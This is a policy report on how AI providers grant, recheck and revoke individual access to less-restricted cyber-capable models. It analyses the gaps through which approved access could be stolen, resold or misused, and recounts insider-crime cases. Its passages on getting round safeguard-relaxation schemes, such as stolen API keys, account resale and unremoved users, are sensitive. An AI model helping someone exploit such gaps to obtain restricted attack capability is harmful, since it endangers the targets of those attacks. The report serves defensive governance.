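# Renewing, Rechecking and Revoking Individual Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

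## What special access to dangerous AI capabilities is, and why an approval goes out of date

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with certain tasks, and they run filters that block more of this help. Under a trusted-access programme, a company relaxes a model's safeguards, or opens a restricted model, for users it has approved. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both run such programmes for cybersecurity. With the right approval, a security tester can have a model write a working attack on a piece of software, which the company's ordinary models mostly refuse to do.

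In this report, the *provider* is the company that runs the model and grants special access. A *grant* is one approval, given to a person or an organisation for a stated tier and purpose. The *holder* is the individual who uses the grant. Many holders have access through a *sponsor*, an employer or other organisation that vouches for them.

A provider approves someone based on the facts at the time. That person can later change jobs, lose a laptop, quarrel with their employer or run out of money, and none of these events automatically ends their access. How much this matters depends on which capabilities the approval unlocks.

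### What the models can do

The clearest public measure is a test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body, tests advanced models partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and work through without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not plant a weak route for models to find, as they had in earlier ranges, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

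The runs were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

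Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the Zero Energy test. No security team was watching or responding. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, roughly what an intruder with an existing foothold would have. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off.

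That last condition matters for access programmes because approved holders face fewer safeguards than the public does. The range result is therefore probably a better guide to what a holder could do than to what the public could. It is still imperfect, since OpenAI keeps some safeguards and monitoring in place for approved users, while the institute's published runs had the cyber safeguards disabled altogether.

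### Why the same skill serves both sides

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester looks for a flaw, writes code that exploits it and moves from one machine to the next, just as a criminal would. Unlike the criminal, the tester has permission beforehand and files a report afterwards, but neither shows in the wording of a request to an AI model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer about to patch the code or from someone planning to exploit it.

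Both uses are already common. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but warns that attackers can now exploit long-neglected flaws on a new scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described attackers turning red-teaming software, which security teams use to rehearse attacks on their own organisations, against real targets. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers ran the software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

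Refusing everybody would be simpler, but it would hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them run into high refusal rates across the leading models. So providers began to consider who was asking as well as what they asked. They now rely partly on facts about the person where they once relied on a filter, and those facts change over time.

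One might object that guarding these grants is pointless when attackers already have open models. The NCSC gave this some support when it said that the attacks it was seeing used no new weaknesses and gave attackers no new capability. I think the objection would have some force for the lower tiers if the gap between open and restricted models were closing everywhere.

It is much weaker for the newest models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, itself a leading model in July, never completed Zero Energy. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It later measured a narrower gap, but would not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. A restricted capability may therefore stay scarce for months rather than years, and who has access to it matters during that time.

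### What approval changes

Approval mainly gives a user access to AI that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of special access, completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI reserves for the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

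The gap in skill was far smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did best on a harder one under the standard limits. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Much of the danger in granting upper-tier access thus comes from releasing a capability that the ordinary model already has but withholds.

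Anthropic's programme has three tiers: defensive work, authorised offensive testing, and testing of critical systems such as power grids. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier.

These programmes are recent. OpenAI opened a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected firms use its unreleased Mythos model for defence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). A week later OpenAI said it would widen its pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed. In August OpenAI delayed Astra because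 of its hacking ability, and on 10 August it launched the Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The company announced an expansion in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and by 6 October the programme had its three tiers and covered Mythos models as well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and allowed reduced refusals on it only for Daybreak Red.

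The speed of that sequence means an approval can also go out of date because the models it covers get stronger, even if nothing about the holder changes. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring even organisations that already have Red to get a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model. Anthropic's tiers cover models "starting with" certain versions, which suggests that later ones will be added to existing grants.

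### Who holds the access

At the upper tiers, the person with access is usually an employee sponsored by an organisation. OpenAI accepts applications for Daybreak Red only from organisations, though a few individuals have access as an exception. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also reserves its two upper tiers for organisations, with limits of 75 and 25 users. The provider assesses the organisation, and the organisation's administrator then chooses who gets access. The administrator can later add more members of the approved team without a new application, so the provider may never have assessed a particular user individually.

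Independent researchers apply for themselves. They include maintainers of open-source software and bug-bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' products for a reward. Both providers offer them only the lowest special tier. They have no sponsor to vouch for them or to report that something has changed.

The last group is the provider's own staff and contractors. After training GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it to study other people's software and found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and more than 400 in a popular operating system's kernel. People doing this work may have both the capability and, for a while, knowledge of flaws that nobody has yet patched. They get access through their jobs, and the rules for the customer programmes are not written for them.

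### The five grounds of trust

A *ground of trust* is a fact that a grant of access depends on. Five are worth distinguishing, because different events make them untrue and different people notice when that happens.

*Identity* means the access holder is the person named in the application. Anthropic asks individual applicants for an original government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie.

*Control of the account* holds when that person, and nobody else, can act through the account. It is separate from identity, though the two are easy to confuse. If a thief takes over a signed-in session, the provider's record of whose account it is remains accurate, but the provider is wrong about who is using it.

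*Affiliation* holds while the holder is the sponsor's employee or contractor, regardless of what work they do there. *Role and purpose* holds while the holder's current work needs the capability at the approved tier and the holder uses it for that work. A tester who keeps the same job but starts probing a system without its owner's permission still has the role but has abandoned the purpose.

*Reliability* holds while there is no good reason to expect the holder to misuse the access deliberately, or to give in to someone who wants them to. It is a forecast of what the holder would do under temptation or pressure, whereas the other four grounds concern the present. Purpose, for example, is about what the holder is doing with the model now. For its upper tiers, Anthropic requires an organisation to attest that it has background checks in place, so the provider largely relies on the sponsor's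 word about reliability.

Neither company's programme rules give figures for how often these grounds fail. The speeds in the table are rough judgments from ordinary working life.

| Ground | What makes it fail | How fast it usually changes | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A forged or borrowed document | Hardly ever; most failures date from the application | The provider at the first check; later, the document's true owner or the authority that issued it |
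| Control of the account | Theft of a key or live session, malware, sharing or selling a login | Within minutes | The provider, from sign-ins and unusual use; sometimes the holder |
| Affiliation | Resignation, dismissal, the end of a contract, the sponsor's closure | On a single day, often after weeks of notice | The sponsor's personnel office |
| Role and purpose | A transfer, the end of a project, loss of permission to test, drift into other work | On a single day for a transfer, over months for drift | The line manager; the provider in part, from the requests |
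| Reliability | Debt, grievance, coercion, a new loyalty | Over months or years, occasionally overnight | Family, close colleagues, creditors, courts; the provider hardly at all |

Most of the practical difficulty is in the right-hand column. The provider can always stop the access, but it can observe only one ground well, control of the account. A sponsor knows at once when someone changes jobs, but its personnel office may not know that a departing employee had special access to an AI model. For independent researchers, nobody fills the sponsor's role. For its own staff, the provider is also the employer, so it can see whatever an employer sees.

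*Exposure time* is the time between when a reason for trusting a user stops being true and when the user's access stops working. It includes the time taken to notice the change, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect in the software. If a provider learns of a user's resignation six months late, being able to close the account in a second does little to shorten the exposure time.

Providers and sponsors have four basic responses. *Re-verification* means checking again, at any time and for any reason, that a ground for the grant still holds. *Renewal* is a new decision to continue the grant, which otherwise lapses on a set date. The two often happen together, but a provider could renew a grant without checking anything. *Suspension* stops access temporarily while somebody settles a question, and *revocation* withdraws the grant before it is due to end.

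### Being eligible and having access

Discussions of "verified users" often conflate three kinds of check. *Identity proofing* establishes who a person is, usually once. *Authentication* establishes at each sign-in that the user is the same person. *Authorisation* is the decision about what that person may do.

OpenAI's application process for individuals treats sign-in security, identity and approval separately. An applicant registers a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in, and goes through an identity check. OpenAI warns that completing both does not guarantee approval. Repeating one of these checks does little to update the others. A new passport scan will not reveal a stolen session, and someone with a perfect sign-in record may have left the job that justified their access.

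Approval does not give someone working access either. In an organisation with Daybreak, the special settings are off by default. A workspace owner has to enable them for chosen users or groups, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to turn on a toggle for the request. Someone can therefore be eligible to apply, approved or enabled without having used the capability. In large organisations, Anthropic similarly has an administrator assign the grant to a role or workspace. On its smaller Team plans, however, every user gets access automatically, including a new colleague in accounts.

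These layers matter for withdrawal as much as for approval. A sponsor can remove one person from a workspace in moments without affecting the organisation's grant. The provider can end the whole grant, which also cuts off everyone else who relies on it.

### An invented holder

Joanne Pike is a hypothetical penetration tester on a software company's in-house security team. In January the company obtains an upper-tier grant for the team, and its administrator adds Pike to the approved workspace. Pike also hunts bug bounties at weekends, using a personal account with a separate, lower-tier grant in her own name.

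In June Pike moves to the sales department. She is the same person with the same employer, and her account is secure, but her work no longer involves breaking into systems, so the company's grant no longer meets the role and purpose condition. Her access continues because her new manager, who knows about the move, has never heard of the workspace.

She resigns in November, so her affiliation no longer holds either. The company's personnel office knows the date of her last day. Her personal access grant never depended on the company, and she keeps using it for bug-bounty work, the purpose she obtained it for.

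By the following March, Pike's bounties have not covered her rent and she is seriously in debt. The provider doesn't know this, though her bank does. Her identity, her control of the personal account and her stated purpose have not changed. She has broken no rule and may never break one, but the debt is some reason to recheck her reliability, because it makes an offer of money harder to turn down.

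## What the access programmes require after approval

Under the current rules, a provider would never learn about most of what happened to Joanne Pike. Anthropic and OpenAI both set conditions on how approved users sign in, and both monitor for misuse. They rely on the sponsor to tell them when a holder changes jobs or leaves. Neither publishes any later check on a holder's reliability or an expiry date for approvals.

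The table compares the published rules with the five grounds of trust. OpenAI has two columns because it checks individuals and organisations differently. The Anthropic column covers organisations. Anthropic's individual users have no sponsor, so only sign-in rules, identity prompts and monitoring apply to them.

| Ground | Anthropic, organisations | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
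| Identity | Occasional prompts, at no published interval | New ID check if access ends over account security | Sponsor must report changes to its application; no published repeat check |
| Control of the account | Partly automatic: software blocks some insecure setups; sponsor attests to the rest | Automatic: approval can end if the security setting or hardware key goes | Company sign-in at the upper tier; sponsor must report suspected intrusions |
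| Affiliation | Sponsor's word; software checks only the number of users | Not a condition | Sponsor's word |
| Role and purpose | Sponsor's word on role; provider monitors requests | Provider monitors requests | Sponsor's word on need; provider monitors requests |
| Reliability | Sponsor attests to background checks at the two upper tiers; no published repeat | No published recheck | No published recheck |

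### No published end date

Anthropic's programme rules give no date on which access expires or comes up for renewal. The same is true of OpenAI's overview and troubleshooting guides, its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and the August 2026 wording of the addendum, the contract that organisations accept when they apply. Some customers may still have an end date, because Anthropic's applicants agree to further terms in its application portal and some OpenAI customers have their own signed agreements.

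The lack of a date is awkward because much of the evidence used to grant access stops being current. For Red Team Access, Anthropic's middle tier, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two testers with recognised certificates, plus a test report, statement of work or client reference from the last 12 months. One of the testers may resign, and the document will eventually be more than 12 months old. Anthropic has published no requirement to replace either, so a firm could keep its access after it no longer meets the conditions for getting it.

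Meanwhile, a user's access can expand after approval. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), each tier covers "new models moving forward", and Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to the covered models. Anthropic also moved the members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access, its top tier, without reapproving them for current models.

OpenAI is stricter about GPT-6 Cyber, requiring a separate approval and verifying an organisation's security setup before granting access. This is the closest either programme comes to renewal, but an organisation that stays with the older specialised model never goes through it.

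The end dates that exist apply to models. On 1 February 2027, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. Customers will lose that model but keep their approval. Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the people who hold it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

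### Hardware keys for individuals

OpenAI's firmest condition is for people who apply for themselves. They need a paid plan, a hardware security key and Advanced Account Security, a setting that turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary e-mail recovery. The sign-in secret has to stay inside the key, so a passkey (a credential that replaces a password) does not qualify if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager. When someone registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information about its model, and it currently rejects two models from one manufacturer.

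The rule also applied to people OpenAI had already approved. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the start date as 1 September 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that the requirement would begin in September. OpenAI's current pages give existing users until 1 October. Anyone who missed the deadline would keep ChatGPT but return to ordinary model access. In effect, OpenAI rechecked everyone with individual access at once, though only for account security.

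The condition still applies after the deadline. A user who turns the setting off, or whose account no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval. OpenAI tells the user to read the notice, fix the problem and apply again, but doesn't guarantee that they will regain access. If account security was the cause, the user must also repeat the identity check.

A change of subscription can also end eligibility, but OpenAI specifies the new identity check only for security lapses. This makes sense because someone else could have accessed the account during a lapse, whereas a cancelled subscription doesn't suggest that a different person is using it.

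Someone who loses a key can sign in with a spare. Without a spare, they can start recovery with a saved code and then wait 48 hours, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice an impostor. Starting recovery does not by itself remove special access.

Such rechecks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected by the fault. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to approve them.

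The hardware-key rule would be good evidence that whoever signs in to Pike's personal account has her key, but it would provide no information about her job or her debts.

### API keys and company sign-in

Organisations often use a model through software rather than by typing into a chat window. The software authenticates with an API key, a long string of characters that works for whoever has a copy. Someone can steal the key from a laptop or a carelessly published file without signing in as the holder.

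Anthropic tries to limit the damage by making keys short-lived. Organisations applying for any tier must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days and use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at sign-in. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access, the lowest tier, no longer allows static or long-lived keys and requires a second proof that a fake website cannot capture. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own identity system and receives a pass that soon expires.

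Replacing keys every seven days may not be often enough. A key stolen at a random point in its seven-day life has three and a half days left on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve the Zero Energy range was 15.4 hours, so the thief would have time for five such attacks in a row. This is a rough estimate because the test has limits.

Short-lived keys also don't stop someone the sponsor has forgotten to remove. If Pike moves to sales but her old workspace still lists her, she can get next week's credential like everyone else.

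The Claude Console, where customers manage API access, enforces some of these conditions automatically by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets the programme's requirements. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a panel that shows administrators which requirement a workspace has failed.

Anthropic asks organisations in the upper tiers to attest to seven-day key replacement, yet in the Console they must turn API keys off altogether. The attestation may be meant for organisations that reach Claude by other routes, but Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

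The December change may not apply to everyone either. Anthropic says that organisations that joined the older programme keep their existing security terms for the models they were already using. They move to a new tier for the newer models.

Upper-tier organisations must also attest that their users have accounts on the organisation's own internet domain and use devices it controls, and that it restricts outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, so users reach the model through their employer's login system. The published rules do not describe an outside inspection of these controls.

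OpenAI reviews organisations through a separate process from individuals. The verification company Persona first checks the business, and OpenAI then assesses whether the organisation is eligible. For Daybreak Red, an organisation must enforce single sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

Single sign-on ties a holder's access to a current company login, though someone still has to close the login when the holder leaves. It does less to control API traffic, because API access is tied to the project and any software with the project's key can use it. OpenAI's onboarding guide tells customers to keep those keys secure but sets no maximum lifetime for them.

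### Identity checks and resold access

In November, Britain's cybersecurity agency described attackers who bought model access from illegal resellers. This is evidence that a market exists, but not that the access sold there comes from approved accounts. An approved account would probably sell for more than an ordinary one, because its model refuses fewer requests.

Both companies forbid this trade. In a version of its general terms for US government buyers, OpenAI (2026) limits each user account to one person and bans customers from reselling or leasing access. The Daybreak rules also forbid sharing or selling the special access. Anthropic can remove an organisation from its programme for using it to serve customers without explicit approval.

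OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved firms sell the results. In what the companies call a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives a finished product, such as a report or a patch. OpenAI offers this through a partner programme, and Anthropic approves each service separately. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output.

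Illicit resale is a strong reason to recheck who is using an account, but repeating the original identity check is a poor way to do it. That check works better against theft, because a thief cannot easily produce the victim's passport and face. A seller is the person named on the grant, so they could show their own passport, pass a live selfie check and give the buyer access again the same day.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a verification prompt when they access certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, but it doesn't say how often. Such a prompt should work better against stolen accounts than against sold ones.

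Hardware keys make resale harder without preventing it. The seller cannot copy the key, so they would have to lend it or sign in on the buyer's behalf, which would make it difficult to serve many buyers at once. A seller can send an API key to any number of buyers in a message, which is another argument for Anthropic's move away from long-lived keys. OpenAI's address restriction on GPT-6 Cyber would also hinder buyers, unless the seller passed their requests through an approved network.

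How someone uses an account is better evidence of resale. A provider might see sign-ins from two distant places, or a bug-bounty hunter who suddenly works all day and night on unfamiliar targets. An honest holder might also travel or take on a new project, so the provider should ask the holder about such signs before revoking access. Neither company's programme rules list the signs that would prompt a recheck.

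### Who may join an approved team

An administrator can add people to one of Anthropic's upper-tier grants without a new application only if those people belong to the team named in the original application and meet the tier's security requirements.

This gives Anthropic less control than it appears to. Anthropic's published instructions ask an in-house or government team for its name, its lead's name and an approximate headcount, but not for a full list of members. Unless Anthropic collects a list elsewhere, it has to take the sponsor's word that a new user belongs to the team.

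The rule also applies only when someone joins. Pike was on the testing team in January, so the administrator was right to add her. Anthropic advises customers not to grant access to employees outside security work, which implies that she should lose her access in June. But it publishes no deadline for removing someone who changes teams and no requirement to review the list.

Anthropic automatically enforces its limits of 75 and 25 users, and in the Console every organisation administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

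A limit on users gives a full team a reason to remove people who have left, because it needs their places, but a team of 20 with room for 75 has no such reason. The limit also would not show that a team had replaced a tester with someone from the accounts department, because the total would be unchanged. The lowest tier has no default limit on users.

OpenAI's contract deals with a change of role more directly. Under the addendum, a customer may give access only to personnel "with a valid need" for it. That condition applies for as long as the person has access, so Pike's company would be in breach if it left her access on after she moved to sales, though someone there would still have to notice that she no longer needed it.

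OpenAI may also know more about who the users are. The addendum refers to specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI tells customers in its onboarding guide to confirm their approved users. OpenAI does not make clear whether a workspace owner can add a new user without asking it first.

### What a sponsor has to report

The addendum gives organisations two reporting duties. The first is to tell OpenAI about material changes to the information in their application for as long as they use the programme. A later sentence is stricter and makes failure to report any outdated information a material breach. The person who signs also promises to report inaccuracies promptly and in writing.

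How much this catches depends on the application form, which covers the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its intended use. If another company bought Pike's employer, or the security team took up a different kind of work, the sponsor would have a change to report. Her own transfer would probably change nothing on the form, unless she was the main contact.

Second, a customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use of its approved credentials, including an authorised employee's use of the model for an unapproved purpose. A manager who finds a tester probing systems without permission must therefore report it to OpenAI, even if the company also disciplines the tester.

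A sponsor has mixed incentives to comply. It has good reason to choose users carefully, because it is responsible for everything done with its credentials and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that breaks the addendum. The usual contractual limits on the sponsor's liability do not apply.

However, a sponsor that reports a problem takes a risk, because OpenAI can suspend or end the customer's access without a refund. A whole security team might lose its tools because of one colleague. A sponsor that expects this may prefer to remove the person quietly and hope that OpenAI never finds out. A provider could reduce that temptation by promising to suspend only the individual when a sponsor reports promptly, but the addendum contains no such promise.

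Anthropic's public programme rules include no equivalent duty to report changes, although its portal terms may. The gap could matter because several entry conditions concern the organisation's circumstances. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic would not necessarily hear if a firm's owners or customers changed after approval.

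### What providers can see for themselves

Monitoring is the only way the programmes recheck a user's purpose without relying on the sponsor. Anthropic normally requires programme members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and the default period for Mythos models is 30 days. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Under a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, its right to retain data and review use for certain designated models overrides earlier promises not to keep a customer's data.

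Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it within the programme. Anthropic plans to run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure, but the system is not yet generally available. Until it is, Anthropic will presumably have less data from these customers to examine if it becomes suspicious later.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention generally need an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing. When the Blue and Red tiers launched, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was also adding monitoring to detect unauthorised activity.

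Anthropic has in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems being tested approves each test beforehand, because it cannot tell from requests alone whether a test has permission. Its published rules do not require the teams to submit these approvals.

The companies also differ in what they may do about a holder who causes concern but has broken no rule. Anthropic's current wording allows it to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. An October version reserved the same powers without mentioning violations. The emphasis on conduct predates the three tiers. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail that a customer received in September, limited the approval to the uses described in the application and warned of ongoing monitoring.

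OpenAI's addendum is broader, allowing the company to take any action it considers necessary for safety or security, including suspending access or demanding new documents and assurances. Applicants also agree to provide further information after they have access. OpenAI could therefore ask a sponsor to confirm that every user still needs the model, even if it suspects nobody. It has published no schedule for doing so.

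### Other routes and other fields

Anthropic's programme covers customers who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but Anthropic still decides who gets special access. An administrator links the organisation's Google Cloud project or Microsoft subscription by running commands that prove control of it. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

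After approval, an organisation can link more cloud accounts without a new application. One approval can therefore cover accounts, as well as new team members, that the provider did not assess at the start. Anthropic does not publicly describe any later check that the organisation still controls the accounts it has linked.

Biology has separate programmes. Anthropic's cyber grants leave its biology safeguards in place, and researchers apply instead to the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers each institution's governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls.

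Those conditions would need a different kind of recheck from the one used for a hardware key. A laboratory's biosafety depends on its equipment, procedures and staff, so a provider would need fresh evidence from the institution, or an inspection, to know that these were still sound.

### Background checks

The programmes require less on reliability than on any of the other four grounds. Anthropic does not publish which records an upper-tier sponsor's background checks must cover, how recent the checks must be or whether the sponsor must ever repeat them. A sponsor could apparently meet the requirement with a check it made when it hired someone ten years ago. Defense Access has no background-check condition, even for organisations.

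OpenAI assesses an organisation's eligibility and suitability before approving it. For individuals, Biometric Update reports that the company combines a government ID check with other signals, such as the health of the user's device. These checks may keep out an impostor or a compromised computer, but they would not reveal that a genuine applicant had since fallen into debt or come under pressure from someone else.

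A provider might reasonably leave such matters to employers, who know their staff and already have legal duties towards them. This works only if employers recheck staff after hiring and their findings reach the person who controls access to the model. Pike's bug-bounty account is not tied to an employer. The published rules give OpenAI no particular reason to reconsider her access unless she loses her key, changes her plan or starts making suspicious requests.

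## How vetted people became risks: the evidence from insider cases

The access programmes check a holder's reliability at the start, if at all. Whether that is enough depends on when offenders first intend harm. If most already do when they apply, a provider should focus on vetting applicants. But if the intention usually forms later, even a perfect initial check would miss it.

*A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) says that an organisation occasionally hires somebody who is hiding a plan to spy, but that "more commonly" a trusted employee later meets circumstances that make spying look reasonable or even attractive. The passage cites an earlier collection of American espionage cases but gives no figure, so I would treat the claim as informed opinion.

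Individual cases give more to go on. They concern *insiders*, people who misuse access or trust that an organisation gave them.

### An executive who sold his company's exploits

Peter Williams had a very reassuring record for an applicant. He had served in the Royal Australian Air Force reserves and worked for what is now the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an account of the case in the security newsletter Zero Day, reports that in 2008 and 2009 he was on a team that tested security products for Australia's classified networks. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant builds zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed, and sells them to the US government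 and its allies.

Williams admitted the core facts in court. In April 2022 he opened an e-mail account as "John Taylor", contacted a Russian exploit broker and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000. Over the next three years he sold it eight components under separate contracts. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, so he copied the components onto a portable hard drive at the Washington and Sydney offices. He then moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to himself or the company. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports, citing a court document, that Williams discovered a South Korean broker using code he had sold, after which he sold the Russians at least one more tool.

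The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In September 2023 the buyer publicly offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. The US Treasury later identified the buyer as Operation Zero and sanctioned it. US officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

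Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager in October 2024. That same month it learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. The inquiry found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet, but it found no other compromise of the secure network.

In February 2025, Williams told a developer over a video call that Trenchant suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that he was suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's conduct.

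The FBI was running a separate investigation. In June 2025 Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, and sent the code days before he met agents to discuss the thefts. At a meeting on 2 July he told them an insider would most likely have copied the code onto a phone or external drive, which was roughly what he had done. On 6 August the agents confronted him with payment receipts and contracts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him that day. He had kept his access for 40 months after first contacting the buyer, the last ten of them after the company knew its code had leaked.

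Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for. He admitted that his actions cost the company $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The court later ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, in addition to an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day.

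### What Williams said about his reasons

Williams described his state of mind in a letter asking the court for leniency. He wrote that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020, and he also described burnout and financial difficulties. He accepted that depression and burnout had not caused his crimes but said his judgment had suffered. His wife wrote that he had ignored her suggestions to step back from work. His brother wrote that Williams had told him of "significant financial pressure".

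All three had an obvious reason to present him sympathetically, though that doesn't make the letters false. Prosecutors replied that Williams had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. They argued that if he was short of money, it was because he had developed expensive tastes, and pointed to the cars, the jewellery and more than $700,000 spent on holidays. Neither side identified an event that would explain why he began in April 2022.

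A routine financial check might have missed him under either explanation. The pressure Williams spoke of may not have led to unpaid bills on a credit record. His luxury holidays and $1.5 million house might not have looked strange either, given his executive salary. Depression would have left a medical record only if he had sought treatment, and he began therapy after he confessed. In any case, most people with depression are no danger to their employers.

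The best evidence was probably on Trenchant's own network, if it logged the copying. But Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's activity and logs, and he oversaw the inquiry. An access programme that relies on the sponsor's reports has the same weakness. OpenAI requires an organisation to tell it about suspected misuse, but at a company like Trenchant that report might have had to come from Williams or one of his subordinates. A provider could ask each sponsor for a second contact outside the main holder's chain of command. This would take little effort, although it might not have exposed Williams any sooner.

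### Ransomware responders who carried out attacks

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, which helps organisations recover from such attacks. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at DigitalMint, negotiating with attackers on behalf of victims. In 2023 the three used ALPHV BlackCat ransomware against American companies.

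According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the men agreed to give the ransomware's administrators 20% of any ransom in return for the software and an extortion platform. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat* identifies that victim as a Florida medical company and reports that the four other targets did not pay. The attack on one of those four, a doctor's office, led to a leak of its patients' data.

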